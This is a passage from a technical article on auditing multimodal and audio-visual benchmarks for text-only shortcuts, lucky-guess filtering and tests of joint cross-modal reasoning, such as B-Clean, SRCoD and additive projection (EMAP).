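In a hypothetical example, a question about a refrigerator's height might score 0.8 both before and after training. Its bias score s(x) is high but the difference Δs(x) is zero, so the model already had the knowledge it needed. A question about the number of chairs might go from 0.2 to 0.6, so the other questions taught the model something about the answer. Ranking by s(x) finds both questions, while ranking by Δs(x) finds only the one about chairs.

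The procedure took about 36 minutes on one data-centre GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Several questions can be about the same scene, so a model may learn something about the scene in training and use it on the held-out fold. Putting all questions about a scene in the same fold prevents this, and it reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Builders of audio-visual benchmarks should likewise keep all questions about a video in the same fold.

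### Learnable patterns and existing knowledge

The table shows the text-only scores for five benchmarks. VideoMME has questions about videos. MMStar acts as a control because its builders selected questions that require the image. The last column gives GPT-4o's accuracy without images, which isn't directly comparable with the other scores because those are mostly average probabilities.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
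|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Training added 13.6 points on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. An ordinary blind test would not show this difference, because the untrained model scored 25.5 on the VSI-Bench questions and 24.2 on MMStar.

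The CV-Bench figure is less certain. The untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues assigned those answers a random option. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to about 18.4 points, but part of that gain would come from the model learning the answer format. The gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns.

On MMMU, the college-level benchmark, training didn't help Qwen2-7B, yet GPT-4o answered over half of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used knowledge from its original training. Consistent with this, they found that larger language models did better without images on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench. That knowledge could include memorised test questions, which the stress test can't distinguish from general knowledge of subjects such as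 chemistry or art history.

The −0.7 on MMMU is weaker evidence than it looks, because when Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. They also used only 847 MMMU questions, so each training run had fewer than 700, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. They rightly treat a small gain as a lower limit on what a better model could learn. The same caution applies to most audio-visual benchmarks, since many have only about 1,000 questions.

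Brown and colleagues also built a version whose results can be explained. It trains a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, instead of a language model, using features such as the type of object in the question. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for a baseline that relies on common answers. Its score came almost entirely from one feature, the average size of that type of object in the training folds. Dishwashers averaged 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without seeing it. Radiators varied much more, averaging 146 cm with a standard deviation of 110 cm. A benchmark builder can therefore include fewer questions about dishwashers and more about radiators.

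A text-only test won't find shortcuts that also use the picture, such as the rule about tennis rackets. Brown and colleagues leave tests of other inputs for future work. Someone building an audio-visual benchmark could use the same folds to train one model on the question and sound and another on the question and picture.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The effect of training can be much larger when a benchmark has a public training set. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 ReXVQA training questions without their images. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original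 training data is unlikely to have included the test.

The text-only model had learned which answers tend to go with which ReXVQA questions from 100,000 examples that the radiologists hadn't studied. It can't see X-rays, so its score doesn't show that it reads them better than they do. But another developer could include the public training set in a multimodal model's training data and get much of the same benefit without meaning to. To interpret that model's score, a tester would have to run the trained model without images, because testing an earlier version that way would reveal little about what the trained one had learned.

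### Traces left by editing

Benchmark builders sometimes edit a question or picture to change the correct answer, and a model can learn to recognise the edit. For example, benchmarks of unanswerable questions test whether a model declines to answer when the picture lacks the necessary evidence, so builders need many questions that don't fit their pictures.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a question could be answered from the text alone or the image alone. The probes used the internal values of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open image-and-text model that they left unchanged. As in the stress test, they scored each probe on folds of the data it hadn't trained on.

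On MM-UPD, the text-only probe was right 90% of the time, and over 99% of the time in the easiest category. MM-UPD makes some questions unanswerable by replacing the options with ones that don't fit the question or by pairing the question with an unrelated picture. Unsuitable options are visible in the text, which probably explains part of the result. TUBench makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. In its easiest category, an image-only probe was right over 99% of the time without seeing the questions. A probe can get that result by noticing the blank cells.

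Before releasing an audio-visual benchmark with replaced soundtracks, its builders can train a similar probe on the sound alone. If the probe can distinguish the edited recordings from the originals, the editing has left traces that a model could also use.

He and Chen used a probe to filter their own benchmark, VAD-R. They started with 30,386 generated questions and removed those whose text gave away whether they were answerable, which left 8,357. They then used a larger model to check 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the pictures, and kept only the 926 it confirmed. Adding the same number of answerable questions made a final set of 1,852. Text-only and image-only probes both scored about 48% on this set, no better than guessing, since half the questions are answerable.

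### Rewrite, rebalance or delete

When a test flags a question, the builder has to decide whether the fault is in its wording, in the answers across the whole set, or in the idea behind it. *OmniVideoBench* deleted some flagged questions and rewrote others. It first removed questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from one channel, then gave the text of the remaining questions, about 1,500, to DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model. It deleted questions answerable from common knowledge. When the wording gave the answer away, annotators read the model's reasoning to find the clue, then rewrote the question or its options. This left 1,103 questions, and a final check for wrong or ambiguous answers reduced them to 1,000.

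Hu and colleagues sent flagged EvaOmni questions back for revision and retested them before accepting them. This keeps good videos and ideas in the benchmark, but a leaky question can pass a retest by chance. Suppose a model answers such a question correctly 60% of the time without the sound, and the writer makes only cosmetic changes. With one run per retest, the question has a 40% chance of passing each time and a 78% chance of passing at least one of three retests (1 − 0.6³). Hu and colleagues looked for questions the models could answer reliably and also read the models' reasons, which reduces this risk.

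Rebalancing is better than deleting questions when each question is reasonable but the answers are too predictable. "What color is the toilet?" is a fair visual question, but most toilets are white. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), the DatologyAI team gives it as an example of a question answerable without the image. The paper introduces DatBench, a filtered collection of 33 image datasets. If a builder deletes every toilet question that a blind model gets right, the remaining toilets will mostly be other colours. A model could then do well by avoiding "white", the same weakness that researchers found in VQA-CP. Adding some green toilets and keeping some white ones makes it less useful either to guess "white" or to avoid it.

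Where possible, the DatologyAI team also removes the answer options and has a language model judge the written answers. On AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, this lowered the average accuracy of 27 models from 77.6% to 40.5%. The drop shows how much the options helped, though harder judging may have contributed.

Some questions make sense only with their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". For these, the model answers several times with the options in different positions and gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options and four independent guesses, a model guessing at random would get credit 0.4% of the time. But a model that chooses the longest option or the odd one out will choose the same option wherever it appears, so reordering doesn't remove these shortcuts.

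### Pruning with a random-removal control

Brown and colleagues also developed Iterative Bias Pruning, which deletes questions automatically. It removes a batch of questions with the highest bias scores, runs the stress test again on the rest, and repeats. It stops after removing a set number of questions or when no remaining score is above a set limit. The test must run again each time because deleting questions changes the patterns. For example, if a builder deletes many counting questions with the answer "2", "3" might become the best guess.

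They judged pruning by the gap between a model's scores with and without vision. A wider gap means vision contributes more to the score. But the gap can change by chance when a benchmark gets smaller, so they compared pruning with deleting the same number of questions at random.

The MMMU results show why this control is necessary. Pruning 100 questions widened the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another open model, from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random deletions of 100 questions each, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so chance alone could have produced the apparent improvement.

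For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question. For example, they were more likely to remove questions about objects of typical size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, and the remaining 2,362 became VSI-Bench-Debiased. The table shows LLaVA-Video-7B's scores after training on similar questions. The last row is calculated from the other two.

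| Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 2,362 kept | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| 2,768 deleted | 64.3 | 55.5 | 8.7 |

Random deletion left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. Filtering also widened the gap for Cambrian-S, a video model designed for spatial reasoning, from 19.2 to 26.0. But for five other models, which had scored lower without the video to begin with, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Automatic pruning within each question type widened the trained LLaVA model's gap to between 14.1 and 14.7, less than the handwritten filters did.

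The last row shows that the video still raised scores by almost nine points on the deleted questions, so many of them measured vision to some extent. Deletion also changed what the benchmark covers. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the smaller set as a separate benchmark. They didn't rerun the stress test on it, and they acknowledge that pruning may have created new patterns.

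Different versions of the stress test also removed different questions. The language-model version removed 200 questions from VSI-Bench, and only 68 of them were among the 1,000 that the random forest removed. Random choice would give an overlap of about 39. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

### What lucky guesses cost

Filters that delete every question a blind model gets right also delete good questions. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* gives the chance that at least one of M random guesses is right when a question has N options:

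1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

None of these audio-visual benchmark papers reports how many good questions this filtering removes by chance, but the formula gives an estimate. Suppose a builder runs a model once with the question alone, once with the sound added and once with the picture added, then deletes any question the model gets right in any run. A four-option question with no leaks has a 1 − 0.75³ = 58% chance of being deleted because of a lucky guess. A builder with 2,500 such questions would keep about 1,050 and might conclude that most of the originals were flawed.

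A builder loses far fewer perfect questions by deleting only those that the model answers correctly more than once in the same condition. The table shows the share of perfect questions deleted, assuming the model guesses anew in every run.

| A question goes if the model is right in | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| One run out of one | 58% | 27% |
| Both of two runs | 18% | 3% |
| All three of three runs | 5% | 0.3% |
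| At least six of ten runs | 6% | 0.04% |

Removing a question only when every run is right also leaves more leaky questions in the test. If a model can answer a leaky question 70% of the time from the picture, three picture-only runs will all be right only 34% of the time (0.7³). Using ten runs and removing questions answered correctly in at least six raises the chance of catching it to 85%, while removing about the same share of perfect four-option questions. Extra runs help less if the model repeats its first guess.

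The DatologyAI team tested 27 models on questions without showing them the images. If all 27 guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would almost certainly be right, so deleting every such question that any model answered correctly would leave almost none. The team therefore required more correct responses before deleting multiple-choice questions and other questions with few likely answers. For open-ended questions with many possible answers, one correct response was enough. These rules removed 72% of the general questions, a group that includes VQA v2, MMBench and MMMU-Pro.

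If 27 models guessed independently among four options, 13 or more would pick the right answer on less than 1% of questions. But 21 of the 27 models belong to the Qwen or InternVL families and may share guessing habits, so a safe threshold would have to be higher.

The number of draft questions deleted by OmniVideoBench's first filter is not a reliable count of how many leaked. The filter used Gemini 2.0 Flash and removed about 1,000 of the 2,500 drafts. If the model had one run with the sound and one with the picture, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer on 44% of the drafts, or about 1,100. The filter also required a plausible explanation, which should have saved some good questions, but only some, because Asadi and colleagues found that models can write plausible explanations of pictures they never received.

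### B-Clean

In B-Clean, a filter by Asadi and colleagues, each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images, using a prompt that still refers to them. The tester deletes every question that at least one model answered correctly, then compares the models on the rest with the images restored. The tester can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions, plus any training set, and delete further questions that this model can answer. Asadi and colleagues skipped this optional step when they used B-Clean to compare GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

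Two of the three benchmarks have five options per question, so lucky guesses should remove slightly fewer of their questions. The last column shows how much of each benchmark would have remained if no answers had leaked and the three models had guessed independently.

| Benchmark | Options | Questions before | Questions after | Share kept | Share kept with guessing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
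| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 428 | 25% | 42% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 514 | 26% | 51% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 240 | 23% | 51% |

All three benchmarks lost more questions than guessing would explain, so the models found useful clues in the text. But guessing probably accounts for a large part of the loss. If the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions came from a larger group on which all three models could only guess, that group would have had about 1,015 questions (428 ÷ 0.42). Lucky guesses would then have removed about 590 questions, or 45% of all deletions. The same calculation gives 33% for MedXpertQA-MM and 29% for MicroVQA. The true shares would be lower if the models tended to make the same guesses.

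Gemini 3 Pro's results on MicroVQA suggest that B-Clean also removed many questions that did test vision. The model answered about 717 of the 1,042 questions correctly with images, and 335 without. Of those 717 questions, B-Clean kept only about 56 and deleted the other 661. At most 335 of the 661 were questions the model also answered correctly without images, so it got at least 326 deleted questions right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean removed these questions because GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them correctly without the image. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's changes from wrong to right will also have been luck, but probably not most of them.

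On the remaining 240 questions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with images, compared with 62% to 69% on the full benchmark. Random guessing gives 20%. Asadi and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that non-visual clues had inflated the original scores. The filter itself could also explain the fall, because B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A question with the wrong reference answer is likely to survive, since a model that reasons well will be marked wrong with or without the image. And if a model can't interpret the image and falls back on its blind answer, it will be wrong again, which could push its score below chance.

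The DatologyAI team has a filter for wrong reference answers. When all 27 of its models fail a question, GPT-5.2 checks the image, question and answer, and the team deletes the question if GPT-5.2 finds it mislabelled, ambiguous or too blurred to answer. This removed 24% of MMMU-Pro and 42% of the questions about spatial reasoning. GPT-5.2 may also reject some valid but difficult questions. The team accepts this because it has plenty of other questions.

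B-Clean changed the model rankings on two of the three benchmarks, swapping second and third place each time. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points before filtering and trailed it by 1.1 afterwards. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 trailed by 0.4 points before and led by 2.0 afterwards. With about 400 to 500 questions left, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of roughly three points if their errors are unrelated. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is notable, but neither new order is reliable.

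Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering. A new model would have an advantage, because nobody has removed the questions it can guess. Adding it to the filter would remove more questions and change the other models' scores again.

### Filters and audits that use the same models

All three models score zero on the B-Clean benchmarks in the blind runs used for filtering, because the filter kept only questions that all three models got wrong in those runs. The zero scores are therefore not evidence that the questions need images. A new blind run would be more informative, but its result would still depend on how often the models repeat their earlier answers.

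Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions that have no shortcuts, and the builder deletes the 250 it gets right. If the model repeats its guesses on the other 750, it scores 0%. If it guesses again at random, it scores 25%, and if it repeats half its guesses, it scores 12.5%. The filter alone can therefore push a blind score below chance, so such a score doesn't show whether another model would find a shortcut.

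OmniVideoBench has this problem. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 as filters, then reported that Gemini scored 31.3% on the finished benchmark without sound and DeepSeek scored 27.6% with text alone. The paper took Gemini's near-chance score as a sign that the picture wasn't enough. When Lin and colleagues later tested Qwen3.5-Plus without sound, it scored 44.9%. Qwen3.5-Plus is newer and stronger, so filtering doesn't explain the whole difference, but Gemini's score gave little warning that another model could do this well without sound.

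VAD-R's 48% also doesn't rule out learnable patterns. He and Chen filtered the questions with a text probe based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then checked the result with a probe based on the same model. A probe based on another model might still detect a pattern.

EvaOmni's audit reused the two models that had screened it, but it also included two that hadn't, Qwen3.8-Flash and Audio Flamingo 3. These two new models were right far less often on EvaOmni than on Daily-Omni, so reusing the screening models doesn't fully explain EvaOmni's advantage. The check isn't fully independent, though, because Qwen3.8-Flash comes from the same developer as Qwen3-Omni and may have similar knowledge and tendencies.

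### Diagnosing individual questions

Filtering requires judging individual questions, which is harder than estimating how much a whole benchmark leaks. SRCoD, a method from *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), tries to do this by combining an analysis of each question's content with the answers of many models. It sorts image-and-text questions into four types: either input alone is enough, only the image is enough, only the text is enough, or both are needed.

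SRCoD begins with a version of partial information decomposition that estimates the four amounts for a single question. It then fits a statistical model to the answers that a group of AI models gave with no input, the image, the text or both. This statistical model belongs to item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a test-taker's ability from a question's difficulty. It gives each AI model an ability θ for each kind of input, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how strongly ability affects the result. With both inputs, for example, the chance of a correct answer is:

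σ( Σ (aₖθₖ − bₖ) )

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and the sum has four parts: a baseline, the image, the text and their combination. With only the image, the sum includes only the baseline and image parts. The estimates from the question's content influence the fit, but the models' answers can override them. These estimates help when, for instance, a group of models is bad at charts, because without them the models' failures would make a chart look less useful than it is.

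To check the method, Zhang and colleagues had people judge which inputs were enough to answer 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. SRCoD matched the human labels on 61.3% of the questions, compared with 25.0% for random choice, 34.6% for the content estimates alone, and 55.8% for the best earlier method. Simply comparing the models' accuracy with different inputs matched the labels on only 41.5%. Most filters use some form of this comparison, so their decisions about individual questions are probably unreliable.

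At 61.3% agreement, nearly four labels in ten would be wrong by the human standard, which is too many to justify deleting questions automatically. The labels could still help a builder decide which questions people should check first. The human labels are limited too, because they depend on what each person knows. Someone who knows that Cheyenne is the capital of Wyoming doesn't need a map to answer a question about it, while someone else might. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen models. If those models understand molecular diagrams poorly, SRCoD may overestimate synergy. The researchers haven't tested SRCoD on sound or open-ended questions.

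In a second test, Zhang and colleagues mixed good questions with corrupted ones and used SRCoD to select a small subset. On SEED-Bench, a subset one tenth the size of the original benchmark ranked the models almost exactly as the original did. This shows that SRCoD can avoid corrupted questions, but not that it removes questions with natural shortcuts, because the original ranking includes any advantage that models gained from those shortcuts. The DatologyAI team also found that even small random subsets reproduce a ranking when the models differ greatly in ability.

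That team selects questions by how closely success on them follows a model's overall performance. By this measure, about 40% of the questions provided roughly 90% of the total discriminating power. A question with a shortcut can also score well if stronger models are better at finding the shortcut, so the team removes blind-solvable questions first.

### A fair check of the finished benchmark

A builder can avoid much of the circularity by dividing the available models before filtering. With six models from six developers, three could screen the questions and the other three test the finished set. The testing models should be at least as strong as the screening models and do well with the full input.

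Each model should answer several times in every restricted condition, and the builder should choose the deletion threshold in advance. Applying the same threshold to random answers will show how many questions it would delete by chance. If the filter deletes 600 of 1,000 questions using the model's answers and 580 using random ones, it has done little better than chance.

After filtering, the builder can compare the finished set with many random subsets of the same size and the same mix of question types. The mix should match because removing mostly speech questions, for example, could change how much the soundtrack helps even if none of those questions leaked. For an audio-visual benchmark, a useful measure is the testing models' accuracy with all inputs minus their best accuracy with only one channel. The filter was useful if this difference is larger for the finished set than for nearly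 all the random subsets.

Deleting questions can create new patterns, so the finished set also needs another stress test, with all questions about a video in the same fold. People should then check a sample of both the kept and deleted questions, because some kept questions may have wrong reference answers that no model could match, and some deleted ones may only need better answer options.

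## Separating joint reasoning from adding up separate clues

Even when every question in a benchmark is valid, a model can score well without reasoning jointly about sound and picture. It can take one fact from each without relating them, as the item about the cook's state and the colour of his tongs allows. It can also apply a rule such as "a goalmouth plus a roar means a goal". The score alone doesn't distinguish these methods from joint reasoning, so testers need comparisons that do.

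### What a score above chance proves

The simplest argument starts from questions where neither the sound nor the picture alone carries any information about the answer. A model that uses only one of them will score at chance in the long run, so a model that reliably scores above chance must be using both. Chance here means the score of the best fixed answer, which can be high. For example, always answering "no" scores 75% on the item about the alarm that may ring and flash.

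The logic is valid, but real questions seldom meet its condition, and removal tests can't establish that they do. *UNO-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,250 questions about images, video and sound, and reports that 98% of them need both sight and sound. Without the picture, eight of the nine models tested scored between 19% and 28% on the four-option questions, about what guessing gives, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%. A test of only the other eight would have suggested that the sound alone didn't help.

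The 98% and 40% figures can both be right, because a question may require both sight and sound to answer with certainty even if one of them alone rules out some options. On the cook item, the sound alone raises a model's score from 25% to 50%. Such partial clues could account for all of Gemini's advantage.

Crossed items, such as the one about the voice and the lamp, meet the condition by construction. The argument also assumes that the model hasn't memorised the items, because a single remembered frame could reveal the answer. Crossing helps with this, since each picture appears with both answers. But a model that has memorised all four versions will use both channels to look up the right one, and will answer every item correctly without comparing sight and sound.

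Even on clean crossed items, a model can beat chance without comparing the voice with the lamp, because adding up separate clues can get three of the four combinations right. The model could give one point if the voice says "red" and one if the lamp is red, and answer "the voice is right" only at two points. On these items, only a score reliably above 75% rules out adding.

### More than either channel alone

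Few benchmarks consist of crossed items, so Lin and colleagues used a comparison that works on ordinary ones. They ran three models on their 750 questions about events in a video, with the sound alone, with the picture alone and with both. The either-channel score is the share of questions that a model got right in at least one of its two single-channel runs. A model that only pools what it can already answer from one channel shouldn't beat this score when given both.

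| Model | Format | Sound only | Picture only | Either | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Multiple choice | 22.7% | 14.9% | 32.3% | 42.7% | 10.4 |
| | Open-ended | 9.9% | 6.9% | 16.3% | 41.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple choice | 26.1% | 22.4% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 9.9 |
| | Open-ended | 14.7% | 7.5% | 20.8% | 46.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Multiple choice | 20.5% | 19.7% | 37.1% | 53.3% | 16.3 |
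| | Open-ended | 12.3% | 9.1% | 20.3% | 46.9% | 26.7 |

All three models beat their either-channel scores in both formats, but the gains are much smaller on multiple-choice questions, possibly because of guessing. Lin and colleagues reproduce two multiple-choice questions of this kind in full, and each has four options. If the rest do too, a model that guesses blindly will be right in at least one of its two single-channel runs 43.75% of the time (1 − 0.75²), but in its one run with both channels only 25% of the time, an apparent loss of almost 19 points.

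With four options, a model that learns nothing from either channel alone would have to work out a quarter of the answers from the combination and guess the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 43.75%) just to match the share of questions that at least one of two single-channel runs would get right by guessing. With ten options, it would have to work out a tenth. The multiple-choice gains of 10 to 16 points therefore probably understate what the second channel contributes. An easy remedy is to run the model twice with both channels too, and count a question as solved if either run is right.

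The published figures allow a rough check on how much of the either-channel score is luck. If success with the sound alone were unrelated to success with the picture alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro would answer 42.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in at least one of the two runs. It actually answered 41.9% correctly. The same calculation comes within two points of the actual score for every model and format. If a question's wording revealed the answer, models would tend to get it right in both runs, so there can't be many such questions. The pattern fits lucky guesses, but it would look the same if the sound revealed the answer to some questions and the picture revealed the answer to others.

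Lin and colleagues also counted individual questions for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. It solved 212 only with both channels and 77 with one channel but not with both, a difference too large to be chance. Yet going by the percentages, the model solved 182 questions from a single channel, so it got 42% of those wrong when given both channels. A model that had found an answer in the soundtrack, rather than guessed it, should seldom lose it on seeing the picture. Either many of the 182 were lucky guesses or the extra channel often distracted the model.

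OmniQA's screening may push the other way, because it favoured questions that a model solved only with both channels.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the union of what each channel supplies can't explain the benefit of having both. This is true only for the union of correct answers, because combining separate clues can also produce a benefit. On the cook item, each channel alone scores 50%, so two independent guesses give an either-channel score of 75%. Both channels together score 100%, a gain of 25 points, even though the item has no synergy.

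Without answer options, the gain on the cook item would be far larger. A model with only the sound could identify the state but would have to guess among all possible colours, so the either-channel score would be close to zero. Open-ended questions remove most lucky guesses from the comparison, but they make it easier to mistake two separate facts for joint reasoning. The gains of about 26 points show that the models used both channels, but not how they combined them.

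### Predicting combined scores from single-channel skill

Chen and colleagues compared models with each other instead of comparing runs of one model. Besides their combined questions, they assembled 2,480 that need only one channel, so every model has a score for sound, P(sound), a score for pictures, P(picture), and a score for questions that need both. Across nine models, this formula fits the combined scores closely, with an R² of 0.976:

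P(combined) ≈ 1.033 × (P(sound) × P(picture))^2.19 + 0.242

Chen and colleagues call this a compositional law. The last term is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because the exponent is above one, the curve gets steeper as the single-channel scores rise. The researchers interpret this steepening as synergy that emerges in strong models.

A curve can be steep without any such synergy. Suppose a question requires two facts from the sound and two from the picture, and a model picks up each with probability p. It picks up all four with probability p⁴, which is 6% when p is 0.5 and 41% when p is 0.8. Accuracy rises faster as p increases, even though the model only collects the facts. In the formula, such questions would have an exponent of two.

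The formula also fails outside the range of the nine models, predicting 127.5% for a model with perfect scores on both channels. Within the range, it predicts 47.1% for Qwen3-Omni and 41.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did worse on both sound and pictures. But Gemini scored 44.9%, and Qwen3-Omni scored 42.1%. Single-channel skill clearly matters a great deal for combined questions, but the fit gives little evidence of whether a model does anything more than gather clues.

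### Averaging out the interaction

Additive projection, or EMAP, addresses that question directly. Hessel and Lee introduced it for models that take text and images, though it works for any two inputs. The full reference is Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*. A model is additive if its score for each possible answer is a number that depends only on the text plus a number that depends only on the image. Anything else is an interaction. Additive projection takes a trained model and removes the interactions from its scores:

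1. Run the model on every text in the test set with every image, including all the wrong pairings. With N items, this takes N² runs.
2. For each item, average the scores that its text receives across all the images.
3. Average the scores that its image receives across all the texts.
4. Add the two averages and subtract the mean of all N² runs.

In symbols, where f is the model's score for an answer, t is a text and v is an image:

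EMAP(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

Hessel and Lee prove that the projected scores are the closest additive approximation to the model's own scores, measured by squared error. The tester then compares the accuracy of the two sets. If the projected scores are less accurate, interactions between sight and sound were helping the model.

The table applies this to the earlier voice-and-lamp and alarm cases. A perfect model gives "yes" a score of 1 when "yes" is correct and 0 when it isn't, and answers "yes" when the score is above 0.5.

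| Question | Sound | Picture | Model's score for "yes" | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the voice right? | "Red" | Red lamp | 1 | 0.5 |
| | "Red" | Green lamp | 0 | 0.5 |
| | "Green" | Red lamp | 0 | 0.5 |
| | "Green" | Green lamp | 1 | 0.5 |
| Does the alarm ring and flash? | Ringing | Flashing | 1 | 0.75 |
| | Ringing | Dark | 0 | 0.25 |
| | Silent | Flashing | 0 | 0.25 |
| | Silent | Dark | 0 | −0.25 |

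For the lamp, every average is 0.5, so every projected score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the model can only guess. For the alarm, the scores change but every answer stays correct, because a model can solve that item by adding up separate clues. Two yes/no inputs allow 16 different yes/no questions, and Hessel and Lee note that additive models can answer 14 of them perfectly. The exceptions are the lamp question and its opposite, whether the voice is wrong.

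Additive models soon fail as the number of inputs grows. Hessel and Lee generated over five million random logical functions of three yes/no features per channel, and an additive model couldn't reproduce any of them exactly. They take this as evidence that cross-modal reasoning generally needs interactions between channels. But people don't write questions at random, and some of their questions can be answered by adding up separate clues from each channel.

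A question may need reasoning even if it needs no interaction, and Lin and colleagues' ring item is an example. With the invented numbers from earlier, the picture supplies 1985 − 2020 = −35, the sound supplies 60, and the answer is their sum, 25. An additive model could give each candidate answer y a score of −70y from the picture and 120y − y² from the sound, and 25 would have the highest total. Yet most people would say that finding a birth year from a spoken age and a calendar takes reasoning, because you have to recognise which numbers matter and how they relate before you can add them.

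A drop in accuracy under projection is also evidence more about the model than about the question. On the lamp item, projection lowers a perfect model's accuracy to 50%, even though an additive rule can reach 75%. This is because the projection is the closest additive approximation of one model's scores, which is not necessarily the most accurate additive rule. Hessel and Lee accept this limit and say the method shows how a particular model behaves on a particular dataset.

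### Ten tasks, before and after

Hessel and Lee first tried the method on artificial data that can't be solved by adding up separate clues. They generated pairs of random vectors, presented one as "text" and the other as an "image", and asked whether their dot product was positive. They then tested LXMERT, an image-and-text model from 2019, on VQA v2 and GQA, two datasets whose builders had balanced the questions so that models would need the image. The other seven tasks use social media posts that nobody had balanced.

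The last column shows a separate linear model that can only add. Measures differ between tasks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Interactive model | After projection | Separate additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 99.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| VQA v2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | not tested |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | not tested |
| Instagram: purpose of the post | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
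| Instagram: how caption and picture relate (first task) | 74.4 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| Instagram: how caption and picture relate (second task) | 81.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Twitter: how text and picture relate | 53.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular | 64.2 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Twitter: sentiment (603 posts) | 75.5 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Twitter: sentiment (about 4,000 posts) | 80.9 | 80.7 | 76.1 |

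On the artificial data, projection lowers a nearly perfect model's accuracy to chance, as it should. On VQA v2 and GQA, it lowers LXMERT's accuracy by 30 and 19 points. The remaining accuracy is close to the 44% and 41% that text-only models achieve, so most of it may come from the question alone.

The large drops need careful interpretation because just looking for an object that the question names counts as an interaction, as with the fork questions in POPE. For an audio-visual benchmark, the relevant interaction is between sound and picture, with the question held fixed.

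The social media results are the best argument for the method. On the larger set of sentiment posts, the interactive model beat the additive one by almost five points, but projection lowered its score by only 0.2 points. The interactive model was evidently better at using text and picture separately, which a comparison of the two models would not have shown. Projection caused a noticeable loss, 2.4 points, only on the Twitter task about how text and picture relate. On the other six tasks, the model and its projection gave the same answer more than 95% of the time.

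### Substitutes for current models

The method requires a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues' 750 questions would take 562,500 runs per model, each with a whole video. Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 items, but even one such sample takes 250,000 runs.

A second obstacle is that the method averages a model's scores for the same answer across many runs, so it needs a fixed list of answers. LXMERT chose from about 3,100 for VQA v2. In most current benchmarks, each item has its own options, so "B" means something different in each one, and a model that writes its answer freely has no list. Many of the N² pairings, such as a question about tongs with a picture of a fish tank, also make no sense, and the model's scores for them may be erratic.

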